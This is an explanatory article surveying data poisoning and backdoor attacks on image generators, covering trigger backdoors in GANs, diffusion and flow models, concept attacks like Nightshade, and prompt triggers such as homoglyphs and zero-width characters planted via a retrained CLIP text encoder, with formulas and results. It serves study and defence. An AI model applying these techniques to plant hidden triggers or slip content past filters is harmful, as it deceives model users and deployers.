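# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on image generators: trigger backdoors compared with attacks on whole concepts

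## What are data poisoning and backdoors, and where can they enter an image generator?

Data poisoning means changing what a machine-learning model learns by inserting or altering examples in its training data. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn to turn written prompts into pictures from large collections of captioned images, and an attacker who reaches that process can corrupt them in quite different ways. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, 2023) altered Stable Diffusion so that a prompt about a dog still produced a dog, but adding an invisible zero-width space to the start of the prompt produced a cat about 66% of the time. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that draws a cat for every prompt containing the word "dog".

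The model with the hidden character has a trigger backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal chosen by the attacker. This signal is called the trigger. The model that always draws cats was changed by a concept attack, which corrupts an ordinary word or style and needs no secret signal. "Dog" is the attacked concept and "cat" is the destination concept. A poison sample is a training example made by the attacker, which for a text-to-image model is an image with its caption.

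### How the models make images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent representation, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that list. Variational autoencoders organise the space of these representations so that a random point in it also decodes into a plausible new image.

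Diffusion models start from noise and clean it up. As Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, set out the method, training first destroys a real image $x_0$ by mixing it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero as the step number $t$ rises, so at the last step, often the thousandth, only noise remains. A neural network, the denoiser, takes the noisy image and the step number and learns to predict $\epsilon$. To generate a picture, the software starts with pure noise and uses the denoiser to remove a little of it at each step until an image is left.

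Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model: it runs this process on latent representations, which are much smaller than the images themselves. Zhai and colleagues divide it into three modules. The text encoder turns the prompt $y$ into vectors $c$; it comes from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions. The image autoencoder converts an image $x$ into a latent $z$ and back. The denoiser takes the noisy latent $z_t$, the step $t$ and the text vectors $c$, and predicts the noise. The text reaches the denoiser through cross-attention layers, which work out for each region of the image how strongly each piece of the prompt should affect it. The training loss is

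$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\Big[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\,\Big]$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser with its weights $\theta$. The trainer takes a captioned image, encodes both halves, adds a known amount of noise, and penalises the denoiser by the squared difference between the noise it predicted and the noise that was really there. The text encoder and the autoencoder usually keep their existing weights meanwhile.

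Nothing in this loss checks whether a caption is true. If enough pictures of cats carry captions about dogs, the denoiser lowers its loss by steering the image towards a cat whenever $c$ stands for "dog". Trainers also blank out some captions so that the denoiser learns to work without text, and at generation time the software exaggerates the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. This strengthens whatever the text vectors have come to mean, including any errors. An attacker who runs the training can also change the loss itself, for instance by adding a term that applies only to captions containing the trigger.

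### Kinds of poisoning

The vocabulary of the field comes from image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, sort attacks by what the attacker wants. An indiscriminate attack tries to lower accuracy across the board, and they write it as a game in which the attacker moves first:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_v, w_*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_w L(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\, w)$$

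The attacker picks the poison $D_p$, and the victim trains on it together with the clean data $D_{tr}$, producing weights $w_*$. The attacker wants those weights to perform as badly as possible on separate validation data $D_v$. Lu and colleagues tested their solution to this problem on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With poison equal to 3% of the training set, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network fell from 94.95% to 89.41%. Flipping labels at the same rate lowered accuracy by only 0.16 points.

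A targeted attack makes a model commit a chosen error without affecting its general performance. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that always mistakes one breed of dog for a cat. Lu and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as an attack that makes a model misclassify one particular test example.

The standard example of a backdoor is a stop sign with a sticker on it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) took training images of American traffic signs, added copies with a small yellow square pasted on, and relabelled the stop signs among those copies as speed-limit signs. The resulting network scored 89.3% on ordinary images, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, so a routine accuracy test would have missed the backdoor. It classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs.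 When the researchers photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They also found groups of neurons in the network that fired only when the sticker was present.

Taxonomies differ on whether backdoors are a kind of targeted attack. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists the two separately, while Struppek and colleagues treat backdoors as a special case of targeted attacks in which the trigger picks out the inputs. A concept attack fits neither scheme neatly. Like the misread dog breed, it needs no trigger, but it corrupts a word that any user may type.

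Poisoned data also differs in whether its labels look correct. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) defines a dirty-label backdoor as one that puts the trigger on images from other classes and changes their labels to the attacker's class, as Gu and colleagues did with their stop signs. Anyone who looks at such an image can see that its label is wrong. The paper defines a clean-label backdoor as one that puts the trigger on images already in the attacker's class and leaves their labels unchanged. This is harder to do because a network can learn what an aeroplane looks like from the aeroplane and ignore the trigger beside it. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) therefore also altered the CIFAR-10 images, either with small perturbations or by blending them using a GAN, to make their natural content less useful to the network and the trigger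 more useful. None of the 20 poison samples per dataset that a loss-based filter ranked as most suspicious was clearly mislabelled. Poison without a trigger can also be clean-label, as in the indiscriminate attack by Lu and colleagues, which kept every label correct. For text-to-image models, the caption takes the place of the label, so a photograph of a cat captioned "a dog in the snow" is dirty-label poison.

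Poisoning changes a model through its training, whereas an adversarial example is used after training and leaves the model unchanged. An adversarial example is an input with changes too slight to notice that make an honestly trained model err. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a non-malicious program. To use a backdoor in a classifier, an attacker must both influence the training and later get the trigger into an input. The techniques overlap in clean-label poisoning, where attackers use the mathematics of adversarial examples to craft training images.

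### Where an attacker can get in

The largest entry point is training data scraped from the web. According to Shan and colleagues, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 were trained on between 500 million and 5 billion web images, with little moderation beyond an automated check that removes pairs whose captions lack substance or do not match the image. An attacker can post poisoned images with captions online and wait for a scraper to collect them. Because the check removes mismatched pairs, the attacker has a reason to prefer clean-label poison, in which the caption appears to match the image.

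Fine-tuning data can also be poisoned. Companies adapt public models using their own smaller datasets, in which each poisoned sample has more influence. The attacker may also be inside the organisation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, consider one compromised member of a data-collection team who adds a few dozen poisoned images.

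Outsourced training gives the attacker much more control. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who sends a contractor a description of the network, gets the weights back, and checks only their accuracy on held-out data. The contractor can add poisoned data, change the training settings, or set weights by hand. Zhai and colleagues assume the same degree of control for text-to-image models, reasoning that few users can afford to train one themselves.

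The last entry point is a downloaded model or one of its components. Gu and colleagues retrained the upper layers of their backdoored American sign classifier on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of Swedish signs without the trigger but only 61.6% of those with it, so part of the backdoor had survived. Struppek and colleagues attacked only the text encoder, planting a backdoor in under two minutes. They suggest an attacker could spread the file through a look-alike web address or a malicious code repository. Most users plug in a text encoder without training it further, so retraining is unlikely to remove such a backdoor.

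Papers with "poisoning" in their titles can assume different threat models, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Zhai and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the training and writes the loss function, while Shan and colleagues assume one who can only add captioned images to the training pool and cannot observe the training.

The effect of poison also depends on which training run it reaches. Training from scratch begins with random weights and is expensive. Shan and colleagues cite about 150,000 GPU-hours, or $600,000, for the first version of Stable Diffusion. Continued training updates an existing model on newly collected data, so poison that arrives in an update has to override what the model has already learned. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were all trained this way from earlier versions. Personal fine-tuning happens on a user's own copy, often with 10 to 20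 pictures by a single artist. Glaze and Mist, two tools that artists apply to their pictures to frustrate imitation of their style, target this kind of fine-tuning and assume that most of those pictures are protected. A concept attack on a base model has to work with a far smaller share of the data, but if it succeeds, it reaches everyone who uses the model.

### How researchers measure the damage

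Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. A pretrained recognition network converts every image into a list of features, and FID measures how far apart the two clouds of features lie, using their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

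The subscripts stand for real and generated images, and a lower FID is better. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, Stable Diffusion scored 12.97 before any attack and 12.75 with the dog-to-cat backdoor. The test prompts contained no trigger, so a backdoor attacker would want the FID to stay the same, but in a concept attack a rising FID may be a sign of success. For scale, the small model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch scored 17.2 when clean, and pure random noise scored 49.4. The two papers used different models and different numbers of images, so their FID values can't be compared with each other.

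The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for a text. Its useful range is narrow. In the same experiments by Shan and colleagues, the clean model scored 0.31 and random noise scored 0.20. Zhai and colleagues compute the score twice for each backdoored image, once against the user's prompt and once against the attacker's target text, to see which one the image matches better.

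Attack success rate is simple to measure for a classifier. Chen and colleagues define it as the probability $\Pr(f_\theta(x^b)=y^t)$ that the model $f_\theta$ gives an input with the trigger, $x^b$, the attacker's label $y^t$. A generated image has no single correct answer to check against, so a person or a model has to judge it. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each backdoor to recognise tampered images. Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 images per attacked concept, had CLIP sort them into a list of objects or styles, and counted every image that landed outside the attacked concept as a success. This measure counts a toaster as a success even if the attacker intended a cat, and clean models already show a "success rate" of up to 8%. Shan and colleagues also asked 185 people to rate how accurately the prompt described the image, and counted the two lowest of five grades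 as success. Some images that passed as correct were still unusable, such as a dog with six legs.

Struppek and colleagues doubted that a single rate could describe the behaviour of a poisoned generator. They instead measured how much more similar the text encoder's vectors for two prompts become when both contain the trigger. This measure is precise, but it does not assess the generated image. Success rates of 66% in one paper and 90% in another may therefore measure different things.

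### How much poison researchers thought it would take

Shan and colleagues set out to test the belief that a backdoor needs poison in more than 5% of the training set and an indiscriminate attack needs 20%. Both figures come from classifiers. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, a backdoor would need more than 30 million poison samples and an indiscriminate attack 120 million, which would put both beyond the reach of any ordinary person.

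The 5% minimum for backdoors was already wrong in 2017. Gu and colleagues had reported success when backdoored images made up 10% of a set of handwritten digits, but they did not claim that less would fail. Later that year, Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a face-recognition model with about 50 poison samples among some 600,000 clean ones, less than 0.01% of the data, and the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. The 20% figure is more defensible as a description of practice, since Chen and colleagues also call it typical of earlier poisoning research. The experiment at 3% by Lu and colleagues did measurable harm but did not disable the classifier, which was still right 89% of the time.

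The same percentage of poison can also have different effects in different datasets. When Lu and colleagues enlarged a training set of handwritten ones and sevens while keeping the share of poison at 3%, two older attacks grew weaker. But even when a generator is trained on hundreds of millions of images, an attacker who targets one word has to outweigh only the clean images that teach the model that word. Shan and colleagues found that these make up a tiny share of the training data, a property they call concept sparsity.

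## How do backdoors triggered by the input noise work in GANs and diffusion models?

Researchers built the first backdoors in image generators between 2020 and 2023, in GANs, variational autoencoders and small diffusion models. These models took no text prompts, only random noise, so the trigger had to go into the noise. The sticker that Gu and colleagues used against their sign classifier appears in a photograph that somebody takes, whereas the software normally draws the random noise itself. This difference affects both how an attacker can plant the backdoor and who can set it off.

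### A GAN with two discriminators

In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) began with autoencoders. They pasted a coloured square into the corner of some training images and trained the model to rebuild those images as a picture of the attacker's choice, such as the image's negative. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the mean squared error (MSE, the average squared difference between pixel values) was 0.0036 for the negatives and 0.0031 for ordinary images, the latter only 0.0004 higher than for an autoencoder without the backdoor.

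A GAN offers no image to paste a square into. Its training also never specifies which picture the generator $G$ should make from which noise vector, as long as the discriminator $D$ classifies it as real. Salem and colleagues therefore added a second discriminator, $D_{bd}$. The first compares images made from ordinary noise $z$ with the ordinary training images. The second compares images made from noise with the trigger, $z_{bd}$, with a collection of the attacker's choice. The generator maximises the average of two scores:

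$$\mathcal{L}_G = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(G(z))\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D_{bd}(G(z_{bd}))\big]$$

Each discriminator outputs the probability that an image is real. If the generator's output did not depend on the trigger, its images from $z_{bd}$ would look like ordinary ones, $D_{bd}$ would give them a low probability, and the second term would stay low. To raise both terms, the generator has to produce different kinds of images from the two kinds of noise.

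Salem and colleagues triggered the backdoor in their GANs by setting the last value of the noise vector to −100. The other values come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so ordinary sampling will in practice never produce such a vector. On ordinary noise, the backdoored GANs reached an FID of 4.4 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 8.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on CelebA. The MNIST score was 0.8% worse than a clean GAN's, and the other two were slightly better. In those tests, the trigger restricted the output to part of the original data distribution, such as the digits 0 to 4. In a harder test, the trigger made a GAN that normally generated CIFAR-10 objects generate handwritten digits instead. These digits had an FID of 4.6, about 3.4% worse than those of a clean GAN.

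### What a perfect backdoor requires

Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, put such attacks on a more general footing. They consider a company that downloads a finished generator because it cannot afford to train one. StyleGAN, a large GAN that draws human faces, took more than 41 days of computing on a Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU. The attacker wants to supply a corrupted generator $G^*$ that meets two aims:

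- **Target fidelity:** noise from the attacker's trigger distribution, $P_{trigger}$, produces images from the attacker's target distribution, $P_{target}$.
- **Attack stealth:** noise from the normal sampling distribution, $P_{sample}$, produces images from the normal data distribution, $P_{data}$.

Their Proposition 1 gives two conditions that the trigger must satisfy. First, there must be at least as many possible trigger vectors as target images, because a generator turns each vector into exactly one image. A single fixed trigger can therefore produce only one image. Second, if the target images and normal images do not overlap, as when a generator of dinosaur cartoons hides offensive pictures, the set of trigger vectors must have zero probability in normal use. Otherwise, ordinary sampling could land on a trigger, where perfect fidelity requires a target image and perfect stealth rules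 one out.

Under a continuous distribution, every individual point has probability zero, so an attacker who wants a zero-probability trigger can draw one noise vector at random and use that. The vector would look ordinary, unlike the −100 used by Salem and colleagues.

Proposition 2 shows why a real network will still produce some abnormal images from ordinary noise. A standard neural network is a continuous function, so its output cannot jump when its input barely changes. If the trigger lies among the normal noise vectors, and every target image differs from every normal image by at least some distance $\epsilon$, then the images produced around the trigger must cross the gap between the two. Rawat and colleagues define the detection probability as the chance of drawing a noise vector whose image does not belong to the normal data, and prove that it is greater than zero.

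The chance that a randomly sampled noise vector triggers the backdoor can still be far too small to help a defender. For example, if a generator misbehaves whenever all $d$ values of the noise vector are positive, that chance is $2^{-d}$, or about $3\times10^{-39}$ for a typical vector of 128 values.

### Why adding images to the training set was not enough

The attack that takes the least effort would be to add target images to the training data. When Rawat and colleagues tried this on GANs, they had to poison at least 10% of the data to get recognisable target images, and at that level the backdoor was poorly hidden and training became unstable.

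Without a conditioning input such as a label or caption, adding images to the training set can only change how often the generator produces each kind of image. If the training set holds $n$ clean images and $p$ poison samples, a generator that learns the data faithfully will produce target images a fraction $p/(n+p)$ of the time, whether or not the noise contains the trigger. With 10% poison, about one picture in ten would be the attacker's, and any customer would notice. The attacker can't link the trigger to the target images through the data alone, because training images don't come with noise vectors attached, whereas a poisoned stop sign image includes both the sticker and the false label, and a captioned image includes both words and a picture. Backdooring an unconditional GAN therefore requires connecting the trigger with the target during training, as the second discriminator does.

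At the opposite extreme, an attacker can leave the original generator unchanged and add a second one, with a switch that selects the second when the input is the trigger. This "computation bypass" meets both aims perfectly. A defender who can inspect the model's internals will see the extra branch immediately, but one who can only send it requests over the internet cannot find it.

Rawat and colleagues designed three attacks between these extremes. All of them minimise a loss with one term for each aim:

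$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathcal{L}_{stealth} + \lambda\,\big\lVert G^*(z_{trigger}) - x_{target}\big\rVert_2^2$$

The second term is the squared distance between the picture the trigger produces and the picture the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts. The attacks differ in the first term and in which model weights they change.

TrAIL (Training with Adversarial Loss) trains a generator from scratch, using the normal GAN loss as the stealth term. The attacker needs the full training data and the skill to train a GAN.

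ReD (Retraining with Distillation) retrains a copy of a finished generator $G$. The stealth term is the squared difference between the outputs of the copy and the original on the same ordinary noise. Because the original's outputs serve as the targets, the attacker needs no training data.

ReX (Retraining with Expansion) also starts from a trained generator but freezes its weights. The attacker adds units to several layers and trains only those units. Within this expanded block, the new units receive no input from the original ones, and the outputs of both are combined at the end of the block.

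Rawat and colleagues' target was an icon of a devil's face, which looks nothing like the training images. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. All the figures except FID are squared distances from the devil icon, so a small number means the image closely resembles it.

| Generator | Output with the trigger | FID on ordinary noise | Closest of 1 million random outputs | Closest output found by optimisation |
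|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | n/a | 51.4 | 1,078 | 263 |
| BAAAN | 1.02 | 54.3 | 337 | 0.22 |
| TrAIL | 2.26 | 53.6 | 857 | 0.51 |
| ReD | 0.003 | 51.5 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 0.003 | 51.6 | 1,078 | 363 |

Every attack reproduced the devil icon closely, and none raised the FID by more than three points. Drawing a million random images did not help the defender, since even the closest one did not resemble the icon. This kind of inspection works against plain data poisoning because the poisoned generator produces target images in its normal output.

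The last column shows the results of a more directed search, in which the defender picks a suspected target image and uses gradient descent to look for the noise vector whose output comes closest to it. This search uncovered the icon in the generators attacked with BAAAN, TrAIL and ReD, but it requires the defender to have some idea of what the hidden picture is. It also failed against ReX on both GANs, perhaps because the separate units gave the search no useful gradient to follow. However, a defender who examines ReX's expanded weight matrices can see large blocks of zeros where the old and new units do not connect.

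Both patterns had exceptions. On a small variational autoencoder, the search by optimisation easily found the ReX backdoor. On StyleGAN, a variant of ReX left weights that looked normal. The researchers hid a picture of a stop sign in the model by replacing one layer with a larger one, which added 4.7 million parameters, about 18% of the model's original size. The attack took less than a day, compared with 41 days to train StyleGAN on the same type of GPU, and changed the pixels of ordinary faces by about 2% on average. Rawat and colleagues concluded that the search by optimisation seemed to be the only remaining way to detect it.

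They also tested whether the trigger's position matters. TrAIL failed on MNIST when the trigger was a vector of zeros, the most probable point of the normal distribution, and its FID rose from 7.9 to 277.5. ReD and ReX worked with that trigger and with one whose entries were all 100. To hide a range of pictures, the researchers set the first half of the noise vector (fifty entries) to zero and let the second half vary. This gave them infinitely many triggers, as Proposition 1 requires, yet ordinary sampling has no chance of producing fifty exact zeros. A generator of handwritten digits then produced varied pictures of clothing whenever the noise had this form.

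### Moving the end of the diffusion process

Diffusion models need a different method because they have no discriminator to duplicate, and their training loss never compares a starting noise with a finished picture. They learn the link between the two by reversing the forward process, which gradually mixes a training image with noise. An attacker can therefore add a second forward process that begins at the target image and ends at noise containing the trigger.

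Two groups worked this out within months of each other. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, called their attack BadDiffusion. Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, used a slightly different path. With $y$ for the attacker's target image, the three processes are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Ordinary:}\quad x_t &= \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon\\
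\text{BadDiffusion:}\quad x_t &= \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \big(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon\\
\text{TrojDiff:}\quad x_t &= \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\gamma\,\epsilon
\end{aligned}
$$

As $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from one to zero, the first term of each line disappears. In the ordinary process, this leaves pure noise centred on zero. In BadDiffusion, it leaves noise of the usual strength centred on $r$, a training image with the trigger pasted onto it. In TrojDiff, it leaves weaker noise centred on $\mu = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the trigger image and $\gamma$, between zero and one, sets the strength of the noise.

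The difference is visible in a single pixel, whose value can range from −1 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose the pixel's value is −0.6 in the starting picture and the trigger is white at that position, so $r = 1$. For a white patch, Chen, Song and Li set $\gamma$ to 0.1, which makes $\mu = 0.9$. The table gives the pixel's average value at several points, followed by the standard deviation of the noise around it.

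| $\bar\alpha_t$ | Ordinary | BadDiffusion | TrojDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 ± 0 | −0.60 ± 0 | −0.60 ± 0 |
| 0.81 | −0.54 ± 0.44 | −0.44 ± 0.44 | −0.15 ± 0.04 |
| 0.25 | −0.30 ± 0.87 | 0.20 ± 0.87 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| 0.01 | −0.06 ± 0.99 | 0.84 ± 0.99 | 0.84 ± 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 ± 1 | 1 ± 1 | 0.90 ± 0.10 |

The ordinary pixel fades towards zero, while the other two drift towards white. A model trained to reverse all these paths turns noise centred on zero into a normal picture and noise centred on the trigger into the target.

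The two attacks handle denoising differently. In BadDiffusion, each forward step adds a small share of the trigger, $(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,r$, where $\alpha_t$ is the factor for that one step and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all such factors so far. For poison samples, Chou and colleagues therefore train the denoiser to predict the noise $\epsilon$ plus a multiple of $r$. They set the multiple so that the standard sampler, which removes noise step by step, also subtracts exactly the right share of the trigger at each step. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker then only has to change the starting noise.

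In TrojDiff, the denoiser still predicts only $\epsilon$, so the sampler has to subtract the trigger, using formulas that contain $\mu$ and $\gamma$. The attacker must therefore control both the starting noise and the sampler. The victim uses the normal sampler and sees nothing wrong.

### How well the diffusion backdoors worked

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned public diffusion models for 50 passes over CIFAR-10. They measured the attack's success by the mean squared error (MSE) between the image the trigger produced and the target image. In one test, the trigger was a grey box and the target was a picture of a hat. A clean model had an MSE of 0.241. The MSE fell to 0.158 with 5% poisoned data, 0.007 with 10%, and about 0.00001 with 20%, where the output was practically identical to the target.

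The paper concludes that 5% poison is enough in most settings. Its figures suggest that this overstates the result for fine-tuning, where the error had dropped by only a third. Training from scratch for 400 passes with 5% poison did produce a near-perfect hat, but that model's ordinary images were worse, with an FID of 18.0 against 8.5 for the fine-tuned model.

On larger face images, 256 pixels wide, the trigger was a pair of glasses and the target was a cat. A 20% poison rate cut the MSE from 0.385 to 0.003, and a 50% rate cut it to 0.00002. FID also improved slightly, from 8.43 for the clean model to 7.51 at the 50% rate. The CIFAR-10 models also had a better FID after the attack than before it, at least with moderate amounts of poison. This improvement can't be credited to the backdoor, because the attacked models had received additional training and the original had not.

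In BadDiffusion, a poison rate of 10% means that the attacker applies the altered forward process and the altered loss to 10% of the training examples. This is different from a poison rate for a scraped dataset. If someone uploaded the same pictures to the web and an honest trainer collected them, the model would train on them with the ordinary forward process and loss, as it would on any other pictures.

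Chen, Song and Li tested a wider range of targets. Their triggers were a white patch in the corner of the noise and a picture of Hello Kitty blended into all of it, with $\gamma = 0.6$. The triggered model had to produce one class from its training data (horses, for CIFAR-10), one class from outside it (handwritten eights) or one fixed picture of Mickey Mouse. They fine-tuned existing models for 100,000 steps and used a classifier to judge the outputs for the two class targets. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 and the standard sampler or its altered counterpart.

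| Target | Trigger | FID on ordinary noise | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean fine-tuning) | n/a | 4.60 | n/a |
| Horses | Hello Kitty | 4.74 | 90.1% success |
| Horses | White patch | 4.70 | 79.3% success |
| Handwritten eights | Hello Kitty | 4.78 | 99.3% success |
| Handwritten eights | White patch | 4.81 | 99.8% success |
| Mickey Mouse | Hello Kitty | 4.59 | MSE 0.00001 |
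| Mickey Mouse | White patch | 4.63 | MSE 0.000015 |

The comparison is fairer than in BadDiffusion because the clean model received the same additional training. The success rate for horses also looks better given that the classifier recognised only 90% of real horse photographs. In a test with a faster sampler called DDIM, the backdoor's success rate was zero after 20,000 training steps and 85.9% after 50,000.

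The results depended on how much randomness the trigger contained. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Hello Kitty noise looked much like ordinary noise, and the success rate with horses fell to 83.4%. With $\gamma = 0$, the white patch contained no randomness, and the handwritten eights came out with a grey patch in the corner. Chen, Song and Li explain that the model cannot turn fixed pixels into varied ones. Similarly, by Proposition 1, a single whole noise vector cannot produce many different outputs.

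BadDiffusion's triggered noise is ordinary noise with a shifted centre, so in principle either kind could produce any given vector, and perfect stealth is impossible by the other half of Proposition 1. In practice, the overlap is tiny if the trigger is large. A box of 14 by 14 pixels covers 588 colour values, and moving each of them by 0.5 separates the two noise distributions by about 12 standard deviations. Shrinking the box reduces this separation. When Chou and colleagues varied the size of the grey box, the MSE for the hat rose from 0.013 with a box 18 pixels wide to 0.233 with one 4 pixels wide, about the same as with no backdoor.

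BadDiffusion's backdoor also weakened when the standard sampler was replaced with a faster one that takes fewer steps, as many users do. With a stop-sign trigger and 10% poison, the MSE was 0.009 under the standard sampler but about 0.13 under the faster samplers DDIM and DPM-Solver, close to the 0.148 of a clean model. The altered loss had compensated for the standard sampler's arithmetic, which differs from that of the faster ones. Chou and colleagues also found by accident that clipping the estimated picture to the valid range from −1 to 1 at every step disabled the backdoor. For the hat at 20% poison, clipping raised the MSE from 0.00001 to 0.109 and left the FID unchanged. They suspected that clipping weakens the trigger's influence, but left the mechanism to later work and warned that a better attack might get around it.

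### Generalising the method

The same three researchers extended the attack the following year. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, built one framework for unconditional and conditional diffusion models, including models trained with a related method called score matching. The idea fits into one line, which Qi and Xu (2024), in *TrojFlow*, take from *TERD*, a defence that tries to recover the hidden trigger from the model:

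$$x_t = a(t)\,x_0 + b(t)\,\epsilon + c(t)\,r$$

The coefficient $a$ fades out the picture, $b$ adds the noise, and $c$ adds the trigger. BadDiffusion and TrojDiff each set these coefficients by hand for one kind of model. According to *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025), *VillanDiffusion* derives them from the picture and noise schedules, together with a correction term. The attacker therefore doesn't have to design a new process for each model. Because the framework includes conditional models, it also applies to text-to-image generators, where the trigger can be placed in the prompt.

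Qi and Xu then attacked flow models, relatives of diffusion models that learn to turn noise into pictures along a path with no added randomness. Stable Diffusion 3 uses this technique. In the version they attacked, rectified flow, training pairs a noise vector with a picture and teaches the network to follow the straight line from one to the other. The attacker can pair noise containing the trigger with the target picture, without changing the loss formula or the sampler.

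On CIFAR-10, the Hello Kitty trigger produced horses 94.1% of the time, and FID for images generated from ordinary noise rose from 4.19 to 4.66. After 20,000 training steps, the attack worked 75.6% of the time, while TrojDiff's success rate was still zero at that point. Qi and Xu attribute part of the gain to rectified flow being easier to train.

They also tried the trigger recommended in Proposition 1, a single random noise image that looks like any other. It produced a picture close to the target (MSE 0.024). But noise near the trigger also produced the target or a badly degraded image, the leakage that Proposition 2 predicts for a continuous network. Qi and Xu reduced this leakage by training the model to turn the surrounding noise into normal pictures. This shrinks the suspicious region and also defeats a defence that looks for inputs whose output hardly changes when the noise is disturbed.

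### Who could use such a backdoor

All the successful attacks require someone to alter the training and then supply the model. In Chou and colleagues' scenario, a third party publishes a fine-tuned model for download, and the user accepts it after checking its FID, which may be better than the original's. This is plausible because people do share modified versions of Stable Diffusion this way, and ReD and BadDiffusion show that the additional training can take little compute.

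In normal use, the program draws fresh noise for every picture, and Proposition 1 requires a trigger that it will practically never draw. To produce the hidden image on a victim's system, the attacker therefore needs a way to control or predict the noise. Rawat and colleagues consider an insider who can set it directly, and an attacker who knows or guesses the seed, the starting number from which a computer calculates its "random" values. The supplier of a model could even publish example code with the seed already set, and make the resulting noise vector the trigger. The victim can prevent this by handling random numbers carefully. In TrojDiff, the attacker also has to run a special sampler.

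Rawat and colleagues argue that a backdoor could do harm even if nobody triggers it. A company that learned its generator could produce illegal images might have to withdraw it and examine every product trained on its output. This risk is to the company's reputation, and it arises only if somebody discovers or reveals the backdoor.

Image-editing models are more exposed because their users supply an image, which can contain the trigger. Chou and colleagues gave a backdoored model damaged pictures to repair, and it produced the target image whenever a picture contained the trigger. Customers of an ordinary text-to-image service can't insert a trigger this way, because they type a prompt and the server generates the noise.

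## How can a few characters in a prompt trigger a backdoor?

An attacker can put the trigger in a text-to-image generator's prompt without changing the random noise. The trigger can be a single character. The Latin letter o has the Unicode number U+006F, the Cyrillic о has U+043E and the Greek omicron has U+03BF. These characters are homoglyphs, meaning they look the same on a screen, but software distinguishes them by their numbers. Struppek and colleagues altered Stable Diffusion so that a prompt about a boat on a lake still produced the expected image, but the same prompt with one Cyrillic о produced an image of the singer Rick Astley.

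Before the prompt reaches the text encoder, a tokeniser splits it into numbered pieces, called tokens. Researchers have planted backdoors in the tokeniser, the text encoder and the denoiser.

Someone still has to put the trigger in the prompt. Attackers can type it themselves, for instance to get a pornographic image from a prompt that looks harmless to a filter, as Zhai and colleagues suggest. Struppek and colleagues propose that an attacker could affect other people through a tool that offers to improve their prompts and inserts the altered letter. Prompts that people copy from the web could also contain the trigger.

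### Retraining the text encoder

Struppek and colleagues start with two identical copies of the CLIP text encoder. One copy, the teacher $E$, keeps its weights. The other, the student $\tilde E$, learns the backdoor and later replaces the original encoder in the generator. The training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{backdoor} &= \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v\in X} d\big(E(y_\tau),\,\tilde E(v\oplus \tau)\big)\\
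\mathcal{L}_{utility} &= \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'} d\big(E(w),\,\tilde E(w)\big)\\
\mathcal{L} &= \mathcal{L}_{utility}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{backdoor}
\end{aligned}
$$

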